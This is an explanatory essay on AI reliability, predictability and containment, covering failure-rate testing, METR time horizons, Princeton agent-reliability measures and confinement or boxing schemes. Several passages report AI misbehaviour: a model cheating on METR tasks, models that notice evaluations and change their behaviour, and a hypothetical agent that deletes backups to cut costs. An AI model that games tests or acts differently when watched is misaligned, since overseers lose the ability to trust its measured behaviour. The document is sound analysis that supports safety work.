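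If the model misses one hand during the test, the factory can still make its claim at 95% confidence by planning for about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed once failures appear "astronomical", which seems too strong for a single miss. Repair is the bigger problem, because if the makers retrain the model to deal with that miss, they have a new model that hasn't been tested.

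The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers have to draw them at random from the conditions in which the press will operate, in the right proportions, and judge every result correctly. Three thousand pictures of clean yellow gloves don't show how the system handles dirty gloves or gloves of other colors. Conditions also have to stay the same after testing, so the factory has to rule out slow changes such as oil building up on a camera lens.

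Testing alone is impractical for showing that a system meets the aviation target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby use the rule of thumb that after *n* hours without failure, and knowing nothing else about the system, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about 50%. Even that level of confidence at the aviation target would take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. For 95% confidence, these times roughly triple.

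### What knowledge of the design is worth

Regulators certify aircraft to the $10^{-9}$ target, and the safety record suggests they are right to. Their confidence cannot come from testing alone, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to knowledge of how the system works. Engineers show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation is harmless. If they do this well, they have good reason to think the system contains no faults.

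Say that they are 95% sure of this, and that they have no idea how often the system would fail if they were wrong. Call that unknown rate λ. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is

$$\frac{0.95+0.05\,e^{-11\lambda n}}{0.95+0.05\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

This chance never falls below about 96%, whatever λ is. A tester who knew nothing about the design and followed the same reasoning as the 50% rule would put it at one in eleven. In this way, prior knowledge cuts the testing needed about tenfold.

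Most of the 96% comes from the engineers' initial judgement that the system was 95% likely to have no faults, so the result is only as reliable as the work behind that judgement. With no testing, the same formula gives at least 95%. If the engineers had been only 50% sure that the system had no faults, the figure after testing would be about 60%.

Manufacturers can also build up evidence of reliability over time. A new aircraft type needs assurance for perhaps 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year. Each year's experience then supports the next year's flying. The estimated risk per flight is higher for early passengers than for later ones. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects this approach when it depends on accumulated testing alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby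 report that he accepts it when sound prior confidence supports it.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think that neural networks supply that confidence. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does well on its examples. Engineers hope it will then do well on similar ones, but they have no strong way to guarantee this and cannot give reasons why the network must behave correctly in every circumstance. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this work still some way from providing the understanding that assurance needs. Other researchers can prove that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer, but only for fairly simple networks, and the unchanged answer can still be wrong, for example about an oily glove.

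The makers of the vision model usually know that it has faults, because it got some of their own test images wrong. Their confidence that it has none is therefore zero rather than 0.95. Putting zero in the formula removes the floor, so the factory can again rely only on the number of tests it has run. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to place simpler, well-understood guards around the network.

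### Faults too rare to find

Even a very long test may miss most of a system's problems. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical cases in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

In one case, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once in 100 million miles, a rate of $10^{-8}$ per mile, so the total rate is $10^{-6}$ per mile. In the other, 100,000 kinds each occur once in 100 billion miles, a rate of only $10^{-11}$ per mile, but the total is again $10^{-6}$. The same calculation works for the press, with hands in place of miles.

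Now the makers test each car for a billion miles, and each has about 1,000 surprises. In the car with 100 kinds of surprise, each kind appears about ten times. The chance that a particular kind never appears is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000, so the makers will almost certainly see them all. If they can fix them all, the car will have no surprises left. In the car with 100,000 kinds, only about 1% of them appear during the test. The makers fix about a thousand faults, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

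The two cars have the same failure rate during the test, but the makers can tell them apart by checking whether faults repeat. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the rate of failures from unseen faults. It divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the length of the test. The car with 100 kinds of surprise has almost no faults seen exactly once. The other car has about 990, and dividing by a billion miles gives $9.9\times10^{-7}$ failures per mile, nearly its entire original failure rate. The makers can learn this before paying for any repairs, if they can tell whether two failures have the same cause.

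It is an empirical question which of the two cars is closer to real traffic. Koopman suspects that the world has a heavy tail, meaning that rare events together make up a large share of the total. If so, according to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), driving until something fails and then fixing it may never make a car safe enough, though it can help to generalise from each surprise to a whole class of unusual situations. For example, if a worker's oily glove fools the vision model, the factory should try wet gloves, torn gloves and bandaged hands, and not just add pictures of oily gloves.

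Koopman's rule is to test for three to ten times the interval between mishaps that the makers want to claim. The lower figure comes from the arithmetic above, since 95% confidence requires a failure-free test about three times as long as the claimed interval. With a test ten times as long, the makers can still make the claim after up to four mishaps. At that length, claiming one critical mishap per 100 million miles requires a billion miles of testing, which Koopman puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

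### Reliable systems that cause accidents

People could still get hurt even if a system passed all of these tests. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither reliability nor safety implies the other. Reliability concerns whether components do what their specifications require, while safety concerns whether the whole system avoids harm, which also depends on how the components interact and whether the specifications were right.

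One of her examples is a chemical reactor, which she takes from the process-safety writer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the settings, as specified. But it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

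The oil sensor, the computer, the valves and the alarm all met their specifications, so more reliable versions of any of them would not have prevented the release. Preventing it required working out what freezing the settings would do at each stage of the reaction, which is a question about the design of the whole plant.

An unreliable system can also be safe, as when the press keeps halting for no reason. More reliability can even reduce safety. Leveson points out that a stronger tank will burst less often but may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher.

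Many accidents combine both problems. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two, then as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again. The classifiers were unreliable, but the car detected something in the road throughout. It never predicted her path because of the way it combined its sensors' reports. Either a better classifier or a design that tolerated classification errors would have helped.

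Bloomfield and Rushby say that many of the worst recent failures came at least partly from unexpected interactions between working components. For AI, they still focus on component failure because current AI components fail so often. That seems a sensible priority for the vision model. For the company's agent, Leveson's point matters more, because greater reliability will not protect the backups if the specification covers only cost.

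### The cost of a stricter bar

Nobody has failure rates of the IEC 61508 kind for general agents. The nearest thing is a comparison between two rather low bars. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, first estimates how long a skilled person takes over each task. For each model it then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

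$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long the agent spends on it.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The last column divides one by the other:

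| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

So requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the tasks by a factor of between four and ten. It can also change how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. This reversal may be chance, because the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could lie anywhere from 27 minutes to nearly three hours.

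An 80% success rate is still low by the standards of safety engineering. Even SIL 1, for a function needed less than once a year, requires success more than 90% of the time, though it counts only dangerous failures. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes at 99% and about 12 seconds at 99.9%.

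Those two numbers are unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the reanalysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The 99% figure falls within that range, so a slight change in the model's ability would change it greatly.

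METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which affects the 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview but not the 80% horizon. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The human times come from people new to the job, who are slower than an employee who knows it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that lengthened every human time by the same factor would change both horizons but not the ratio between them.

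The ratio between the lengths of tasks that agents can complete at 50% and 80% reliability does not seem to be shrinking. METR finds very similar trends at both levels and expects the same at higher ones. If so, agents will take on longer tasks at every level, but a user who wants 80% reliability will still have to settle for much shorter tasks than one who accepts 50%.

Success on these tasks also depends on what testers count as failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on some tasks when METR tested it. Metavert reports a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The 11-hour figure is the relevant one under Pan and colleagues' definition, which covers conduct as well as results.

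These values predate METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

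Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

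An average can mislead a user even on METR's own tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose agent does the same job every week needs to know which of these groups the job belongs to, and it can't learn that from the horizon.

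## Predictability: knowing in advance what a system will do

The company could test the agent on its weekly job by running the job ten times and counting the successes. Ten successes would be good evidence of how the agent will do on that job, but little evidence of what it will do when a supplier starts billing in dollars. People call a system predictable if it succeeds consistently at the same job, or if they can tell in advance what it will do in a new situation, and they use the word in a couple of other ways too.

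### Four meanings of the word

Predictability can mean reproducibility, where the same input gives the same output. Arm treats this as a key measure of predictability and asks whether a system should react in the same way when its inputs are equivalent. This is harder to achieve when equivalent inputs are not identical. The press's vision model always gives the same answer for the same image, but it may classify one photograph of a glove as a hand and another of the same glove, taken a tenth of a second later, as sheet metal.

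Arm also wants access to the data, code, hardware version and software releases that a system uses. Language models show why this access matters. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that its answers can still vary, because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which can change with the load on the server. A company that sends the same prompt twice can't see that load.

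Predictability can also mean that outputs stay within a known range. Arm says an AI system's outputs must be bounded and designed to serve as input to a larger system. The vision model can output only "stop" or "run", so engineers can design the rest of the press to handle either without knowing in advance which it will be.

"Predictable" can also mean that a system's confidence is a good indicator of whether it is correct. Pan and colleagues use the word this way, asking whether an agent is correct when it is confident. A system is calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent that gets 70% of invoices right and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the accounts staff decide which invoices to check. The agent also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence in its successes than in its failures.

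The last meaning is foresight, an observer's ability to tell what the system will do and when it will fail. None of the other three guarantees it. The vision model is deterministic and has only two outputs, yet its response to an oily glove surprised everyone at the factory.

A process can be random and still have a well-known failure rate. University at Buffalo's *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model* gives the example of an insurer who expects 10 of 100 similar houses to flood within five years, with 95% confidence that the number will be between 5 and 15. The insurer can set a fair premium without knowing which houses will flood. If the houses stand close together, the expected number is still 10 but the range is wider, since one river can flood them all. In the same way, a thousand presses running the same vision model could all fail in the same week if workers start wearing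 a new brand of glove.

A system also doesn't have to be calibrated for people to predict what it will do. If the agent reports 99% confidence on every invoice but the staff have noticed that it always gets the foreign ones wrong, they can predict its errors better than its confidence scores can.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made predictability one of four dimensions of agent "reliability", alongside consistency, robustness and safety. Their use of "reliability" is broader than the engineering one. They measure several aspects of behaviour rather than estimate a probability of failure, because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent or which tasks and conditions it will meet.

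The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

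Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, injected faults into about a fifth of the tool calls, and changed the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each violation was.

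The table uses data from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* to show the lowest and highest scores among the 15 models. Each score is an average over the two benchmarks, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure on every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Same types of action on every run | 0.77–0.90 |
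| Consistency | Order of actions | Same sequence on every run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time on every run | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
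| Predictability | Discrimination | More confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Small squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Agents chose similar actions from run to run but did them in a different order. The company's agent, for example, might check a supplier's bank details before paying in one run and after paying in another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

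Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some became much less accurate when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. This is a little odd, since a human clerk would probably find the broken tools harder.

On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Ten of the 15 models score 0.50 or less for harm severity, which means their violations averaged medium severity or worse, though Rabanser and colleagues call these scores generally high.

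The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately so that a good average doesn't hide rare disasters. Their main finding is that over 24 months of development, accuracy improved a lot but reliability improved only a little. The least accurate agent failed 83% of the tasks and the most accurate failed 20%, a fourfold difference. Their reliability scores were 0.69 and 0.85, which fall short of a perfect 1 by 0.31 and 0.15, only a twofold difference.

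The gain also depends on the type of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.89 on τ-bench, but 62.8% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.79 on GAIA, where the model's consistency was only 0.61. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

An agent can also score high on reliability while performing poorly, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents with the same reliability score of 0.82, although one solves 76% of the tasks and the other 26%.

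### What the agents knew about their own failures

Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates the tasks a model completes from those it fails, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

A discrimination score of 0.5 means an agent is no more confident in its successes than in its failures. The most accurate of the 15 agents scores 0.54, which ties for the lowest. If the company used that agent and asked its staff to check only the payments the agent was unsure about, they would find only slightly more errors than if they checked the same number at random.

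The Brier score, which is also the overall score for predictability, is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that answered "50%" after every task would score $1-0.5^2=0.75$. Nine of the 15 models score lower than that, so always answering 50% would have improved their scores.

The researchers asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished the task, when it could review its full record of the work. This confidence can help a user decide whether to accept a draft, but it comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already made. Confidence stated before the agent starts would be closer to a prediction, but is presumably less accurate because the agent has less information. The researchers chose self-assessment because it is the only method available to most users. Companies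 that rent a model usually can't see its internal probabilities, and training a separate predictor requires labelled results.

These figures have other limitations. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work that agents do, and an agent with 80% accuracy on τ-bench fails about five of the 26 tasks, so its discrimination score on that benchmark depends on very few failures. The study used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. The safety scores rely on the judgement of another language model. The study doesn't cover hostile users or any model released since May 2026.

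The researchers also had to correct their own work after an audit found three ways agents could access the correct answers to GAIA questions. Closing them doesn't seem to have changed the trend.

### Two agents that succeed half the time

The researchers also corrected their formula for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$. This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals one quarter. The score for the task is 1 minus the variance as a fraction of that maximum:

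$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1/4}=(2p-1)^2$$

The agent's outcome consistency is the average of this over all *T* tasks:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

Two agents that each succeed 50% of the time on a hundred tasks can get different scores. If one always solves the same fifty and always fails the rest, its *p* is 1 or 0 on every task. Both values give $(2p-1)^2=1$, so it scores 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, its *p* is always one half and it scores 0.

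With only five runs, the second agent would score more than 0, because five attempts can't split evenly. A task with a 3–2 split between successes and failures scores 0.04, a 4–1 split scores 0.36, and five identical outcomes score 1. An agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal chance would average 0.2, so a score near 0.2 is as bad as this test can show for an agent that succeeds half the time.

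The preprint used a stricter formula, which scored a task 0 unless all five runs ended the same way. *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint, reports outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but those figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87, which means that two runs of the same task ended the same way about 72% of the time for the least consistent model and 92% for the most consistent.

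The measure partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended it to be independent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores at least $(2\times0.9-1)^2=0.64$, however its failures are distributed, while one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can still behave very differently.

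Real agents fall between the two extremes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which agents with a 60% success rate on a single run succeeded on all of several runs only 25% of the time.

The agent that scores 1 isn't necessarily predictable to the company. The staff know what it will do with the hundred tasks they have tried, but whether it will solve task 101 is as uncertain as a coin toss unless the fifty tasks it solves have something recognisable in common. If those fifty are all invoices in pounds, for example, the staff can give the agent invoices in pounds and do the rest themselves.

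The random agent, which scores 0, can even be more useful than the consistent one if the staff can tell a good result from a bad one before it takes effect. They can let it try each task five times, and it will succeed at least once 97% of the time. The consistent agent will still solve only half the tasks, however many times it tries. But if the company needs five runs in a row to succeed with no one checking, the random agent will manage it 3% of the time and the consistent one 50%.

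### When predictable failures are better

Rabanser and colleagues say that a system that fails in known ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Whether this is true for the company depends on what it can do with advance knowledge of the failures and how much damage each failure causes.

Suppose one agent gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong, and these make up 10% of the total. A rival gets only 1% wrong, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. With a thousand invoices, the company can send the first agent's hundred foreign ones to an accountant at £5 each, for £500. The rival will make ten wrong payments. The first agent is therefore the better choice if a wrong payment costs more than £50 on average, even though it fails ten times as often.

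That average may be hard to know. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. If one wrong payment in a thousand sends £100,000 to a fraudster, those losses alone add £100 to the average cost of a wrong payment. The rival agent would make such a payment only about once in 100,000 invoices, so several years of records might not contain one. This uncertainty favours the agent whose failures the company can foresee.

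Predictable failures are no safer than random ones of the same frequency when nobody can recognise the dangerous case in time. A factory may know that oily gloves fool its vision model, but this doesn't protect the worker if nobody can tell when a glove has become oily. Predictable failures are worse than random ones when someone wants to exploit them. A dishonest supplier who knows which invoices an agent always gets wrong can send more of them. Random failures are also often less harmful when the task is easy to retry and a bad result is easy to spot.

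### Forecasting success task by task

A company needs a way to predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried. Researchers began by predicting average scores. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) trained regression models on the results of earlier experiments and predicted scores for new languages and model designs more accurately than human experts did.

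*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. Its predictions were within 0.05% in one test and 1.7% in another. It also fitted separate curves to individual tasks, but the curves started at different points and rose at different speeds, and some tasks did not follow the expected curve.

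*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described two ways to forecast how a system will perform on a single task. One is to train an assessor, a separate model that learns from records of which tasks the system passed and failed. The other is to measure what each task demands and compare that with what the system can do. Both methods need results for individual tasks, which a published average doesn't provide.

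*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines 18 scales for rating what a task demands, each with a written rubric that a person can understand and apply. The scales start at zero and have no upper limit, so they can still rate harder tasks as models improve. Researchers label each task on all 18 scales, run the model on the tasks, and use the results to train an assessor that predicts from a task's labels alone whether the model will succeed. The paper reports high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen.

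*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a version of the labelled collection with 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 labels. The items are all text, and most probably take far less time than managing suppliers for a month.

An assessor of this kind would suit the company better than the agent's own confidence, because it can forecast success before the agent starts and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If it gave one job a 60% chance of success and another 98%, the staff would know to do the first themselves. But it forecasts only whether the agent will succeed, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that will leave an invoice unpaid from one that will pay it twice.

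*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tries to predict a model's score on a new benchmark without any test items, using a written description of the task and the experiment. The method is meant to help decide which benchmarks are worth building, not to replace testing. It forecasts a score for a whole benchmark, so it can't be used to predict which of the company's invoices will go wrong.

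### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

All of these methods forecast whether a system will succeed, but not what it will do along the way, which gets harder to predict as the system becomes more capable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this point from the novelist Vernor Vinge's claim that an author can't know what characters much smarter than himself would do.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that people who write a program to play better than any human cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Yet the stronger they believe the program to be, the more confident they can be that it will win. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty*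 for this combination of less confidence about the actions and more about the outcome.

An observer can expect a strong player to win without being able to predict the player's moves, because the observer knows the player chooses moves in order to win. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares this player with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. The observer may be equally unsure about the random opponent's next move, but has no reason to expect that opponent to win.

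The argument applies only to observers who are no better at the game than the player. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) assigns a probability to each of a player's legal moves, based on the values that strong chess programs give the moves. This is possible because the programs judge moves better than the players do. A company could likewise use a more capable model to forecast its agent's actions, but it would then depend on a model whose behaviour is even harder to predict.

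Knowing the outcome is also less useful for a general agent than for a chess program. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal, and nobody cared which pawns it lost on the way to winning. If the company tells a very capable agent to reduce the hosting bill, it can be fairly sure that the bill will fall. But it can't tell whether the agent will negotiate a discount, move the servers to another country or delete the backups, and the difference matters a great deal to the company. It can confidently predict only the quantity that the agent is trying to change, and only if the agent has understood its goal correctly.

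A company that uses an AI agent to reduce a bill can't yet be sure what the bill will be, because current agents often fail at what they attempt. As agents improve, the company should become better at predicting the bill but worse at predicting how the agent will reduce it. At any level of ability, the company can know what the agent has no means of doing. For example, nobody could predict Deep Blue's next move, but everyone knew it would be a legal move on a chessboard.

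## Containment: limiting what a general agent can affect

Containment aims to restrict a general agent so that people who can't predict its next action still know what it cannot affect. Deep Blue was under a similar restriction, keeping to legal moves because neither Kasparov nor the arbiter would have accepted an illegal one. Computer scientists began working on a version of the containment problem decades before general agents existed.

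### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called the service, on private data. He assumed that the computer could already keep the service away from the customer's other files. The service could still harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the data to the program's owner.

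Arm's white paper separates reliability from containment in much the same way. Lampson saw no general technical solution to poor performance, short of certifying the program. But a customer who receives wrong outputs at least has evidence for a claim against the owner, while a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. He thought technical safeguards might prevent leaks, and he called building them the confinement problem.

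Lampson required a solution to stop any confined program from leaking information, even if some programs could no longer do their jobs under confinement. He also pointed out that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. The company's agent could therefore run with or without confinement using the same code.

His simplest rule was total isolation, meaning that the confined program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. He rejected this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. His replacement rule lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must also be confined. Similarly, if the company's agent can hand a job to a second agent whose login gives wider access, the limits on the first agent restrict very little.

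The trusted programs then have to block every path by which data could leave. Lampson sorted these paths into storage that outsiders can read, legitimate outputs such as the service's bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For the last two, he proposed that the customer determine what goes into them and the operating system enforce it. Enforcement may require slowing the program down on purpose. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can instead settle for a limit on how much gets out.

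Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The same doubt applies to all later containment schemes, because a limit covers only the paths that somebody has thought of. Lampson was concerned only with leaks, but the company has given its agent permission to delete files and pay suppliers, so it has to limit the agent's actions too.

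### A bound that does not depend on the agent

Suppose testers find that the agent pays the wrong supplier on one invoice in a thousand. That rate holds only within the operating envelope, so a new kind of invoice could change it. But if the bank refuses any payment that would take the month's total above £20,000, the agent can't spend more than £240,000 in a year, whether it misreads an invoice, believes a fraudster or pursues a goal of its own.

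Let *A* be the set of everything the agent has the means to do in a month, and let *L(a)* be the loss from a particular course of action *a*. Whatever the agent chooses, the company's loss is at most

$$\max_{a\in A}L(a)$$

Better reliability makes the agent choose the bad members of *A* less often, while containment removes them from *A*. Containment requires the company to know what is in *A*, but not how the agent chooses from it.

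Containment is valuable when tests of behaviour become hard to trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some models can now recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. The testing organisation Apollo Research found so much of this recognition in Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of alignment. If an agent behaved well only during tests, its measured failure rate would be worthless, but the bank would still refuse the payment.

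The bound can still be wrong if the company misjudges *A* or *L*. The cap limits payments, but the agent can also send emails, and one that commits the company to a five-year contract could cost far more than £20,000.

Nick Bostrom divides control methods into capability control, which includes limits of this kind, and motivation selection, which shapes what an agent tries to do. In Alfonseca and colleagues' version, one form of motivation selection is domesticity, which means teaching an AI to behave within certain constraints. Training the agent never to spend more than £20,000 is domesticity, while a cap at the bank is boxing, a form of capability control. The two have the same effect unless the agent tries to spend more, in which case only the bank's cap can stop it.

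The other forms of motivation selection also rely on the AI's goals. Designers can give it a procedure for selecting better moral rules (indirect normativity), or add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain (augmentation). Bostrom worries that a superintelligence may satisfy written goals in a way nobody intended. If told to maximise happiness, it might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. He also doubts that incentives would work, because the AI may not trust people to deliver the reward.

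### The price of a tight limit

Containment gets easier and stronger as *A* shrinks, but at the limit the agent is perfectly safe and can do nothing. Bostrom's extreme case is an AI inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered a leakproof system impossible, or at least pointless. If no information leaves the system, nobody can learn anything from it.

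An agent needs some output channel to be useful, and it can also do harm through that channel. With only read access, the company's agent can list the invoices that are due, but the staff still have to pay them. If it can pay existing suppliers up to £5,000 a month, it takes over the routine bills and puts £5,000 at direct risk. Giving it access to the full budget saves the most work but puts £20,000 at risk.

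Some limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness, though. An agent that pays the same forty suppliers every month doesn't need permission to add another, and an agent that trims the hosting bill doesn't need access to the payroll. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus puts it first among ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege works less well for a general agent than for a specific system, because a company that buys an agent for whatever comes up can't say in advance what access the agent will need.

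### An AI that only answers questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined one compromise, which they call an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An Oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. It has no budget or login, so its designers need to worry only about its answers.

That output still affects the world through the people who read it. The Oracle may manipulate them, or they may come to depend on its advice. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude only that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. The comparison seems right, since an agent with a mailbox and a budget can both manipulate people and buy things.

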